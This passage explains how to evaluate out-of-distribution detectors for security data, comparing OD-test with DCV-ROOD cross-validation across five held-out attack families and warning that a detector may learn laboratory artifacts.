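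OD-test's accuracy is also unsuitable for security because it weights the classes equally. The team can still separate datasets as OD-test does, but report the detection rate at the false-alarm rate it has chosen instead of accuracy.

### DCV-ROOD: rotating the families

*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) adapts cross-validation to OOD detection. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others. DCV-ROOD spreads every ID class evenly over the folds but keeps each OOD class in a single fold, so a detector that trains on outliers is never tested on the OOD classes it was trained on.

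With five attack families, the team would train five detectors, each on four families, and test each on the family it was not trained on. All 40 attacks would be used for both training and testing. A single split might leave 24 attacks for training and only 16, from two families, for testing.

In exchange, the result comes from five slightly different detectors, none of which the team will deploy. The final detector would train on all five families and might be somewhat better. The five results also aren't independent, because any two of the detectors share three training families. If the team also needs to tune settings, it has to do so using only that fold's four training families. Each fold also needs its own benign calibration data, or the threshold won't match the detector.

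If the detector doesn't learn from OOD data, rotating the attacks has no benefit, because the team can test a single detector on all 40.

Urrea-Castaño and colleagues checked their cross-validation method against the average of 100 random splits, using eight detectors and 11 pairs of ID and OOD data. They ran the cross-validation ten times and counted how often it found the same significant differences between detectors as the 100 splits. For the detection rate at 5% false alarms, it found each difference in an average of 9.8 of the ten runs. It also produced differences that the 100 splits didn't support, each in an average of two of the ten runs.

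These tests used large image datasets, most with dozens of OOD classes, so they don't show that the method would be as stable with 40 attacks in five families. The 100 splits also came from the same datasets, so agreement with them doesn't show that the results would hold for a new dataset.

That limitation matters for detectors that train on outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and textures as OOD data, this training raised one detector's detection rate from 56% to almost 100%, even though the test used kinds of texture that weren't in the training data. When both the ID and OOD classes came from CIFAR-100, the rate rose only from 34.5% to 35.4%. The texture result may partly reflect features that all images in the texture dataset share.

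The same thing could happen if a team recorded all its attacks in a laboratory and all its benign data on a working network. Holding out one attack family would still leave traces of the laboratory in both the training and test attacks. OD-test can avoid this problem, but it needs outlier datasets from several different sources. A team with one small collection can rotate which family it holds out, then check the final detector on benign activity recorded in the same laboratory. If the detector flags much of that activity too, it has probably learned to recognise the laboratory.
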